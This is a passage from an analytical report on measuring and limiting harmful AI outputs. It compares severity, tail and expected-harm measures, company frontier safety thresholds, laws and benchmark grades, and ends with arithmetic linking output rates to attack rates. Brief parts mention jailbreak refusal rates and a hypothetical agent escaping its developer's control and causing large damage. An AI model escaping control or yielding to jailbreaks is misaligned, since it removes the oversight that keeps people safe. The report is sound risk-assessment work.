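Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the total allowance among the answers. If the developer allowed a total increase of 0.1 in the log-odds over a million answers, each answer could add at most 0.0000001. Every answer in the example exceeds that, so the system would refuse to answer the question for anyone. With a larger allowance per answer, it would answer everyone, including attackers.

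## Severity: counting some outputs as worse than others

A harmful-output rate counts every harmful answer equally, whether it contains an insult or working instructions for a weapon. Suppose model A gives 100 harmful answers per million, each with a severity of 1, and model B gives one per million, with a severity of 1,000. B is a hundred times safer by this rate. But if severity measures damage, A does 100 units of damage per million answers and B does 1,000, so A is ten times safer.

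Yes-or-no counts can also miss harm in real tests. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested four models as AI agents and graded the worst action in each run on a severity scale starting at 0. Without a defence, GPT-4o mini reached level 3 or above in 70% of runs, but only 48% counted as successful attacks on the yes-or-no measure. A filter on the agent's tools cut the yes-or-no rate to zero, but the severity scale still showed some harm. These results come from one test suite and one family of attacks.

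Weighting outputs by severity may matter more as models improve. *HarmProfile* (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 leading models and found that more capable models produced more harmful and more varied material when they failed. If such models also fail less often, the number of harmful outputs could fall while the damage rises.

### Average, cut-off or tail

The simplest way to include severity is to replace the judge's yes-or-no label with a severity score s(x, y) for answer y to prompt x:

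severity-weighted average = Σ P(y | x) × s(x, y)

If every score is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary harmful-output rate. A regulator could instead limit the probability that severity exceeds a stated level L:

P(severity > L) ≤ ε

Another option comes from finance, where conditional value at risk means the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. To estimate it, a tester sorts n outputs from most to least severe and averages the first k:

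mean of the worst share = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

For the worst 5%, k is n/20. The table applies these measures to the two models.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers per million | 100 | 1 | B |
| Severity-weighted average | 0.0001 | 0.001 | A |
| Chance of severity above 500 | 0 | 1 in a million | A |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.002 | 0.02 | A |
| Mean of the worst one in a million | 1 | 1,000 | A |

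The severity-weighted average doesn't show how the damage is distributed, since a thousand small harms count the same as one disaster a thousand times as bad. It also requires scores that are proportional to damage. On a scale from 1 to 5, B's answer could score at most 5, while A's answers would total 100, so B would again look twenty times safer.

A cut-off doesn't need such exact scores, because the judge only has to decide whether an answer's severity is above it. But with a cut-off of 500, a severity of 501 counts the same as a severity of 5 million, and a model that constantly gave answers of severity 499 would pass.

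The mean of the worst 5% reflects how bad the worst answers are. However, when fewer than 5% of answers are harmful, the worst 5% contains all of them plus some harmless ones. The mean is then exactly twenty times the overall average, so both rank models in the same order. A narrower tail separates A and B more clearly, but testers need millions of answers to measure it.

Testers can report a separate rate for each severity level instead of choosing a single number. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) did this for 21 models that had read misleading reasoning from a clinician. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, repeated 59.3% of the suggestions that could cause mild harm, 48.5% of the moderate ones, 37.7% of the severe ones and 25.9% of those that could cause death. In fourteen of the models, the rate fell steadily as severity rose. An overall rate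 would not show this decline, or that GPT-5 still repeated about a quarter of the potentially fatal suggestions.

Severity ratings can also cover harm from what an answer leaves out. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), experts rated 4,249 possible steps in patients' care. Following the AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A judge looking for dangerous content might find nothing wrong with an answer that doesn't recommend an urgent test the patient needs.

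### Whether the tail changes the ranking

Supporters of tail measures argue that models with similar averages can behave very differently at their worst. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compared eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined these scores, h₁ to h₄, into one:

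risk score = −ln[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)]

Their main measure was the mean risk score for the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 per model. It ranged from 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.4 for Llama 3.1 405B, a fivefold spread. The averages over all prompts ranged from 0.16 to 2.15, nearly a fourteenfold spread. Both measures ranked the models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were close on both, swapped places.

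Abhishek and colleagues say that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their main results contain no such pair. In this test, a regulator would have learned little from the tail measure that the average didn't already show. A set of 901 prompts is too small to reveal much about failures rarer than one in a thousand, where the two measures might diverge more.

The size of the differences between models depends heavily on the logarithm. Without the logarithm, the combined score stayed between 0 and 1, and ten of the eleven models had tail means between 0.96 and 1. With it, a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as a rise from 0 to 0.9. Abhishek and colleagues intend the scores for ranking rather than for measuring real harm, but an average depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order.

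### A guarantee for the worst answers

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, developed a filter with a statistical guarantee about the mean of the worst answers. Human ratings define how bad an answer is, but people can't rate every answer before a user sees it. The filter uses an automatic score instead, and a limited set of human ratings determines how strict it must be:

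1. The developer draws many answers to each test prompt, and people rate them.
2. For each possible cut-off, the developer keeps only the answers whose automatic score is below it and records the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt.
3. The developer calculates the mean of the worst share of these ratings and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. The developer chooses the loosest cut-off at which the result, there and at every stricter cut-off, is no higher than the limit α.
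5. When a user sends a prompt, the model draws answers until one scores below the cut-off.

The guarantee is

P(mean of the worst share ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky set of test prompts leads to a cut-off that is too loose. It holds however badly the automatic score matches human judgement. A poor score makes the filter discard more answers, which costs money, but doesn't weaken the guarantee. In the main version, the guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of test prompts grows. Two other versions avoid that approximation but are stricter than they need to be.

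The researchers tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for studying toxic text, with 40 answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest to check it. In place of human ratings, they used scores from Detoxify, a program that rates toxicity. The automatic scores came from versions of Detoxify that they had retrained on biased data.

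The limits on the mean toxicity of the worst half, quarter and tenth of answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, at 95% confidence. All three versions of the method met the limits on the held-out prompts. The main version came closest to the limits and discarded the fewest answers. It needed fewer resources to run as the automatic score agreed better with the stand-in rater.

The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. It doesn't show how well the method would work with human raters, who disagree with one another, or with rare dangers. The worst tenth of 6,000 prompts gives 600 examples to learn from, but the worst one in 10,000 gives less than one. Like other bounds based on sampled prompts, the guarantee doesn't cover prompts that attackers choose.

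### How likely someone is to act on the answer

A severe answer does no damage if nobody can act on it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, therefore multiply severity by likelihood:

expected harm = severity × P(someone carries out the act | the model's answer)

This formula applies to single answers, unlike the risk models that multiply attempts, success and damage over a year. The researchers estimate likelihood from "execution cost", which covers the skill, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved, and assume that likelihood falls as this cost rises. They use a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to score both execution cost and severity from 0 to 5. A threatening message has an execution cost of 1, custom malware 3 and a biological weapon 5.

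Chen, Tam and colleagues found that models refuse high-cost requests more often than low-cost ones. Among requests with a severity of 3, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models complied with 6.9% at cost 1, 1.1% at cost 2 and none at cost 5. They conclude that safeguards are weakest against the threats people are most likely to carry out. Two large collections of real conversations support part of this argument. Harmful prompts in them had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13, while those in standard safety tests had an average cost about 1.5 times as high.

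However, the researchers didn't measure how likely people were to act on an answer, and they gave no formula for converting cost into a probability. They found that the model more often refused requests *labelled* costly. It is reasonable to assume that costly acts are less likely, but how much less likely matters when requests also differ in severity.

Suppose likelihood halves with each extra level of cost. Multiplying severity by likelihood then gives a request with severity 2 and cost 1 more than six times the expected harm of one with severity 5 and cost 5. But if the first would lead to one death and the second to a million, the second has 62,500 times the expected harm. The second would have to be more than a million times less likely than the first for the first to have the greater expected harm.

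Comparing requests of equal severity avoids this problem only if the labels separate severity from cost. Under the scoring instructions, severity also depends on how much expertise someone would need to use the information. And severity 3 covers both advanced cyberattacks and help with nuclear weapons, so the costliest requests within that level may also be the most dangerous. The model may have been responding to differences in severity that the labels don't record.

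Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. On 115 requests that people also labelled for cost, gpt-oss-120b gave the same label 68% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level matters because, across costs 1 to 5 at severity 3, compliance dropped most between costs 1 and 2.

The pattern was also less simple in another model, Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers found a refusal signal in its internal activity for about 80% of requests at the highest cost, just over 60% at the lowest, and just over 40% at costs 2 and 3. If the model's response simply grew stronger with cost, the signal would have appeared least often at the lowest cost.

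Even a correct likelihood would leave out uplift. Almost anyone can write a threat without help, so refusing to write one may prevent little harm. A model's help could make much more difference to someone attempting a difficult attack. A developer who wants to limit uplift therefore has good reason to refuse requests more firmly when the possible harm is more severe, which is the pattern Chen, Tam and colleagues criticize.

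OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* grades unsafe answers on a four-level scale that combines severity and likelihood without multiplying them. The paper found that OpenAI's new training method made unsafe answers milder. An answer belongs in the top level if its worst-case harm is severe or if moderate harm is very likely. A count of top-level answers therefore mixes unlikely severe harms with very likely moderate ones.

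### What experts mean by "severe"

To use any of these measures, somebody has to decide what each severity level means. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defined five levels for a survey of 272 experts. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. For each of 24 AI risks within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among the levels according to how likely each was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these:

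| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained leak of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 identifiable people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million identifiable people |
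| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state |

A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level, because the researchers raised the minimum for level 5 to $100 billion without raising the top of level 4. They raised it after learning in a pilot test that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

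MIT FutureTech, one of the groups behind the study, says that if an event could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. A loss of $100 billion, about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output, is therefore at the same level as human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may not be equally severe for every kind of harm. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

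Averaging the level numbers hides even more. If an expert puts all 100 points on level 3, the mean is 3 and the expert expects at most 99 casualties. If another splits the points evenly between levels 1 and 5, the mean is also 3, but the expected number of deaths could exceed 500,000. In a milder example from the survey, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers the same mean severity, 3.49, but put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second.

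Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. That interval shows the uncertainty in the average, and individual answers varied much more widely. If all 84 participants who reported expertise in this risk answered, their answers would have a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points.

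Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, and a limit on the most severe outcomes would rely on those probability ratings. They also caution that participants were specialists in AI risk rather than trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

### Damage that testing never sees

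Some kinds of damage are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events cause much of the total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, argues that AI losses could become heavy-tailed too. Incidents appear to be getting rarer relative to use, but the largest possible loss from one incident is growing as people give AI more important work. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes one way this could happen, in which small random changes push a system past a critical point and cause a sudden jump in damage. Neither work shows how heavy the tail is for language models.

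The answer makes a large difference to the average. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that nobody can calculate expected losses without first specifying how damage varies between events. Its simplest example is an exponential distribution, in which very large events are extremely rare. A common heavy-tailed alternative is the Pareto distribution. With the smallest event set to 1, it has the formula

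P(damage > z) = 1 / z^a

where a smaller value of a means a heavier tail. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The table shows how much the largest events contribute to average damage when a is 1.1.

| Events included | Share of average damage, exponential | Share of average damage, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 66% |
| Largest 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 53% |
| Largest 1 in a million | 0.0015% | 28% |

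A tester who had seen 1,000 incidents would almost certainly not have seen any from the most damaging one-millionth. Missing those incidents would hardly affect the estimate of average damage if damage followed an exponential distribution, but under this Pareto distribution they account for more than a quarter of the true average.

Severity weighting can't make up for events missing from the sample. If a tester draws 10,000 answers from each of the two models described at the start of this section, there is a 63% chance that A gives at least one harmful answer and a 99% chance that B's severe answer doesn't appear. In that case, B scores zero on the count, the severity-weighted average and every tail measure.

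More accurate judging wouldn't solve this either, although judges do need to improve. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different judge models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, about 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even judges who agreed perfectly would be scoring text rather than the damage it causes, usually on a scale with a maximum. The maximum makes the average score easier to estimate, because no single unseen answer can change the average much. Chen, Shen and colleagues rely on such a maximum in their proof. Real damage has no comparable limit, and a phishing email gets the same score whether a criminal sends it to ten people or ten million.

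Insurers have to plan for the size of a loss, which they can't determine from a severity score of 1 to 5. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that they need larger reserves when losses vary more, even if the average loss stays the same. If one loss could exceed all the others combined, selling more policies can increase the risk of catastrophe faster than it brings in premiums to cover it.

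## Which quantity company policies and laws limit

The companies that build the most capable language models mostly define their safety limits by what a model can do, whereas insurers set limits in money. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, and Anterola and colleagues report that nine of those policies contain capability thresholds.

Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in South Korea to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The companies chose different things to measure. Koessler and colleagues point out that the agreement let each company make this choice, with options including a model's abilities, estimated risk, safeguards and the setting in which people use the model.

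The table compares the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The Anthropic policy is version 3.4, from July, which the company still listed as current on December 2, 2026.

| Threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Baseline | Who decides |
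|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | The same, for high-impact attacks | A world without generative AI | An internal "governance function" |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for novices in making known threats | Automates whole attacks on reasonably defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Tools of 2021 for weapons, none for cyberattacks | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
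| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and runs new kinds of attack | None | The same |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic training, or a substitute for scarce experts in creating new weapons | No threshold | The best AI models of 2023, for new weapons only | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

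Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, identifies catastrophic outcomes and then the abilities an attacker would need to cause them. A model reaches the critical level if it would uniquely enable an attack that could cause such an outcome. The word "uniquely" implies a comparison with existing tools. At this level, Meta stops development unless it can reduce the risk. If a model gives significant uplift without enabling a whole attack, Meta withholds it until safeguards reduce the risk.

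### Harm in the wording, abilities in the tests

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a limit on expected harm. It also has a lower threshold for weapons that could cause "significant but not severe harm", but the company gives no numbers for either level. Its staff work out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, list the minimum abilities a model would need, and test for those. This resembles Koessler and colleagues' advice to derive capability thresholds from an acceptable level of harm, except that Google DeepMind doesn't state the acceptable level.

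The baseline also changes between decisions. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the baseline when it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether it may release the model. Suppose a new model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 10%, and a rival's poorly protected model already does the same. The new model could cross the threshold and still be acceptable to release, because releasing it would add little to the existing risk.

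Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based, which fits because those thresholds don't compare the model with a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for weapons, however, limits uplift. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year prevents each new model from raising the baseline for the next. But testers can't give a control group the internet of 2021, so they have to approximate it by blocking AI tools.

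Anthropic measures a model's help with new weapons by which experts it could replace. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The threshold applies to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Once a model crosses that line, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This limits an increase in probability, although Anthropic gives no number for "significantly". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. Anthropic's original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, defined the precautions needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in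 place. Anthropic now argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

One of Anthropic's other thresholds depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do. It covers AI systems that could sabotage the organizations using them, but only if people rely on the system heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company but not in a homework app.

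All three companies also have thresholds that measure how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than harm. Anthropic's applies if progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies if a new generation of models takes one-fifth as long as equivalent progress took in 2024, and this continues for several months. A threefold acceleration would meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's, though OpenAI also counts a superhuman research agent as Critical. Google DeepMind's threshold applies if progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anterola and colleagues treat this risk separately from misuse because faster research could worsen many dangers without leading to any particular one.

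### What the laws define

California and New York define an outcome and leave companies to work out which models could cause it. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

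SB 53 covers only some routes to that outcome, including expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model may therefore fall outside the definition, although this is the kind of misuse that uplift measures.

The law also sets a baseline by excluding the risk from information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with both AI and the internet did far better than novices with the internet alone, which gives reason to doubt that such information adds no risk.

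SB 53 lets large developers set their own capability thresholds. They must publish a framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities, and they can face civil penalties if they break it.

Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, and it deals with the statutory definition in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices meet California's law and the European code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

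The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly determines which quantity companies limit. Companies that sign it must divide each serious risk into tiers defined by model capabilities. The definitions may also include the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For the four risks the code singles out (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), a company can't use a limit on expected harm alone. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

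The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself uses another quantity, the amount of computation used to train a model. As Koessler and colleagues explain, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They consider training computation a very poor measure of danger, but developers can calculate it before a model exists. They recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination.

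### Why a model can cross one line and not another

Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks but not Google DeepMind's. Three hypothetical models show how much the possible limits can differ.

| Model | Breaks into defended networks unaided | Added damage in an average year | Worst incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tool: 200 more intrusions a year, at $1 million each | Yes | $200 million | $1 million |
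| Scam writer: 20 million more victims a year, losing $100 each | No | $2 billion | $100 |
| Unreliable agent: a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of escaping control and doing $50 billion of damage | No | $50 million | $50 billion |

A limit on ability would stop only the hacking tool. A $1 billion limit on added damage per year would stop only the scam writer, and a $1 billion limit on the damage from a single incident would stop only the agent.

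A test of the hacking tool shows what it can do against a laboratory network. Estimating the expected harm from that result requires a risk model. Restricting access would reduce the harm, but it doesn't explain why the tool could stay below Google DeepMind's threshold, because the company applies that threshold before considering safeguards.

Capability thresholds fit the scam writer less well. Anterola and colleagues estimate that most of the added damage from cybercrime came from simple crimes such as phishing, which neither of OpenAI's cyber thresholds describes. They acknowledge that their comparison with California's $1 billion figure is only approximate, because that figure applies to property damage from one incident.

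OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after concluding that the model had crossed a capability line. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model did have them. It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

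The evidence about ability came from tests of the model. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

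OpenAI decided to release Astra based on a different judgment, that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It reported tests of the safeguards but gave no probability of such harm in the announcement or the framework.

The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the safeguards were specific enough, which OpenAI also decides. The company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*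 (2026) still promised a revision.

### Easier to test, but how much harm is acceptable?

Koessler and colleagues rely on capability thresholds mainly because developers can evaluate abilities more reliably than risk. A tester can give a model a network to attack and record whether it succeeds. But estimating the resulting deaths or losses requires assumptions about attackers that make risk models very uncertain. Abilities are also a better guide to danger than the computation used in training.

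Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to get it to perform. It therefore tests versions that almost never refuse and gives them the best available tools. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its main ones, so that a model doesn't reach a main threshold between assessments.

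Companies also decide which dangers to track partly by what they can measure. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it can build tests for the relevant abilities and the harm could be severe, among other conditions. In 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework because the risk didn't fit these criteria, and said it would handle persuasion through other policies. Google DeepMind kept a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory.

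The main criticism is that companies do not say how much harm they are willing to accept. A complete limit on risk specifies both a severity and a likelihood, as the American aviation rule of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours does. California gives a severity but describes the likelihood only as "material". OpenAI gives a much higher severity and no likelihood, and Google DeepMind gives neither. A cyberattack that caused $10 billion of property damage and no injuries would be ten times California's figure but would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

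Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit that would fill both gaps. The chance that criminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They found that regulators in other industries rarely use risk thresholds without numbers. They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide what society should tolerate. Without such a decision, even thorough testing by the company can't show whether a capability threshold is too strict or too loose.

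Outsiders often can't check the tests either. Anterola and colleagues object that companies rely on private tests. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the company's stricter security standard but criticized its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. OpenAI promises outside testing when it considers this necessary and feasible. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Outside review is required only if the report both covers models that can automate AI research and omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review.

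### Published rates of harmful output

All three companies use measurements of outputs to judge safeguards, but none makes a harmful-output rate its main limit. Google DeepMind counts refusal rates as evidence that attackers are unlikely to get help. OpenAI requires its staff to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first set of classifiers.

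OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented this as evidence of improvement but did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding refusal, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards could still block the answer, and the rate applies only to OpenAI's test set.

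MLCommons, the group behind the jailbreak benchmark, publishes grades based on models' outputs. It launched the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024 with 12,000 hidden prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard. A set of judge models classifies each answer by whether it breaks the benchmark's rules, and the share of answers that break them determines the grade.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
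|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Most of the grades are relative to a reference rate, which comes from openly available models. If the reference models broke the rules in 2% of their answers, a system that did so in 0.9% would be graded "Very Good". If MLCommons later adopted safer reference models with a rate of 0.5%, the same system would be graded "Fair".

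"Excellent" is the only grade with a fixed limit, and the limit applies to the measured rate, not to an upper bound. A system that gave 11 bad answers to 12,000 prompts would qualify with a measured rate of 0.09%, although the 95% upper bound would be about 0.15%. If the judges wrongly flagged one in 500 harmless answers, a perfectly safe system would miss the grade.

An "Excellent" grade therefore applies only to single answers to ordinary prompts, since the benchmark did not use jailbreaks at its launch. The overall grade also does not account for severity.

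## Turning a limit on harm into a limit on outputs

An "Excellent" grade doesn't show how much damage a system that earned it would do. Company policies, by contrast, name severe harms but don't give a rate of harmful outputs that would keep those harms rare enough. Simple arithmetic can connect the rate of harmful outputs to the rate of harm if someone supplies a conversion factor (the added chance of a harmful event per harmful output obtained).

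All the numbers in the following example are invented. A service gives 10⁹ responses a year, and one in 100,000 goes to someone seeking help with a particular kind of attack that would kill 1,000 people. A regulator tolerates 0.001 added attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. Experts put the conversion factor at 10⁻³. The limit on outputs follows in three steps:

1. Would-be attackers receive 10⁹ / 100,000 = 10,000 responses a year.
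2. They may obtain 0.001 / 10⁻³ = 1 harmful output a year.
3. The harmful-output rate on their requests may therefore be at most 1 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁴.

In general,

highest harmful-output rate = A / (N × c)

where A is the tolerated number of added events a year, N is the number of requests that attackers make in a year and c is the conversion factor.

One harmful output among 10⁹ responses is 10⁻⁹ of all responses, so the same limit looks 100,000 times stricter when it applies to all traffic than when it applies only to attackers' requests. The choice also changes the amount of testing needed. By the zero-failure rule, a tester needs 30,000 clean answers if they sample requests like the attackers', but three billion, or three years of the service's output, if they sample ordinary traffic.

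### How much depends on the conversion factor

| Conversion factor | Highest harmful-output rate on attackers' requests | The same limit as a share of all responses | Harmful outputs attackers may obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 100 a year |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 a year |
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ | 1 in 100 years |

A model that gives harmful answers to one in 1,000 of these requests easily meets the limit in the top row but exceeds the limits in the other two. Only the experts' opinion of what attackers can do with the model's answers changes the result. If experts disagreed about the conversion factor as much as they did about a deadly outbreak in the survey by Parry and colleagues, the output limit could vary 200-fold.

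A regulator could avoid estimating the factor by assuming its highest possible value. If each harmful output can lead to at most one attack, the factor can't exceed 1, so a harmful-output rate of 10⁻⁷ would satisfy the harm limit whatever attackers can do. Confirming that rate would take 30 million clean answers, and the calculation would still rely on the assumed 10,000 requests a year.

### The same deployment in other quantities

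The limit on each string's probability has to be much smaller than 10⁻⁴, because 10⁻⁴ is the limit for all harmful wordings combined. If a request has 10¹² possible harmful answers, each may have a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁶. A certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ per string, like the strict one in the medical tests, would only limit their total probability to 100, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

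The conversion factor is the uplift from a single output, measured as a difference rather than a ratio. Trials usually measure a person's total gain, so researchers have to divide it by the number of outputs that person used. A gain of 10 percentage points from 100 harmful outputs gives an average factor of 10⁻³.

A capability threshold considers the model without safeguards, which answers all 10,000 requests. With a factor of 10⁻³, it would add 10 attacks a year. Safeguards would have to cut that 10,000-fold. A developer could do without them only if each answer added no more than 10⁻⁷ to the chance of an attack. That is too small for a trial to detect, so the developer would again have to test for related skills.

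### What 3,000 participants or 3,000 years would show

At 95% confidence, and with no failures, the evidence needed for the middle row of the table is:

- 30,000 clean answers, to show that the harmful-output rate is at most 10⁻⁴
- 3,000 participants who all fail, to show that the conversion factor is at most 10⁻³
- 3,000 years without an attack, to show by observation that the model adds at most 0.001 attacks a year

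A developer can collect 30,000 answers automatically, but a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about 30, which people would have to check by hand. The test is also strict: a model with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. Passing doesn't show whether attackers will use other prompts or what they could do with an answer. With one harmful output a year, the model would add 0.00001 attacks a year if the conversion factor from outputs to attacks were 10⁻⁵, and 0.1 if it were 10⁻¹.

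To estimate the conversion factor, researchers would give each participant a harmful output and a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. With 3,000 participants, this would cost about $37 million at the eight-week biology trial's cost per person. If everyone fails, no control group is needed, because a person's gain from the output can't exceed their chance of success with it. However, if one person in 1,000 could do the task unaided, a group of 3,000 would contain at least one success 95% of the time. Researchers would then have to compare two groups, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 39,000 people in each. Even if everyone failed, researchers still wouldn't know how more skilled attackers would do, how closely the stand-in matches a real attack, or how often attackers obtain harmful outputs.

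A looser output limit takes fewer answers to test but more participants to justify. With a conversion factor of 10⁻⁵, the output test needs only 300 clean answers, but researchers need 300,000 participants to show that the factor is that low. With a factor of 10⁻¹, 30 participants are enough, but the output test needs three million clean answers.

Each of the two experiments has a 5% chance of passing a model that is exactly at its limit, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Raising that to 95% would take about 37,000 answers and 3,700 participants. Neither experiment would show that attackers make only 10,000 requests a year.

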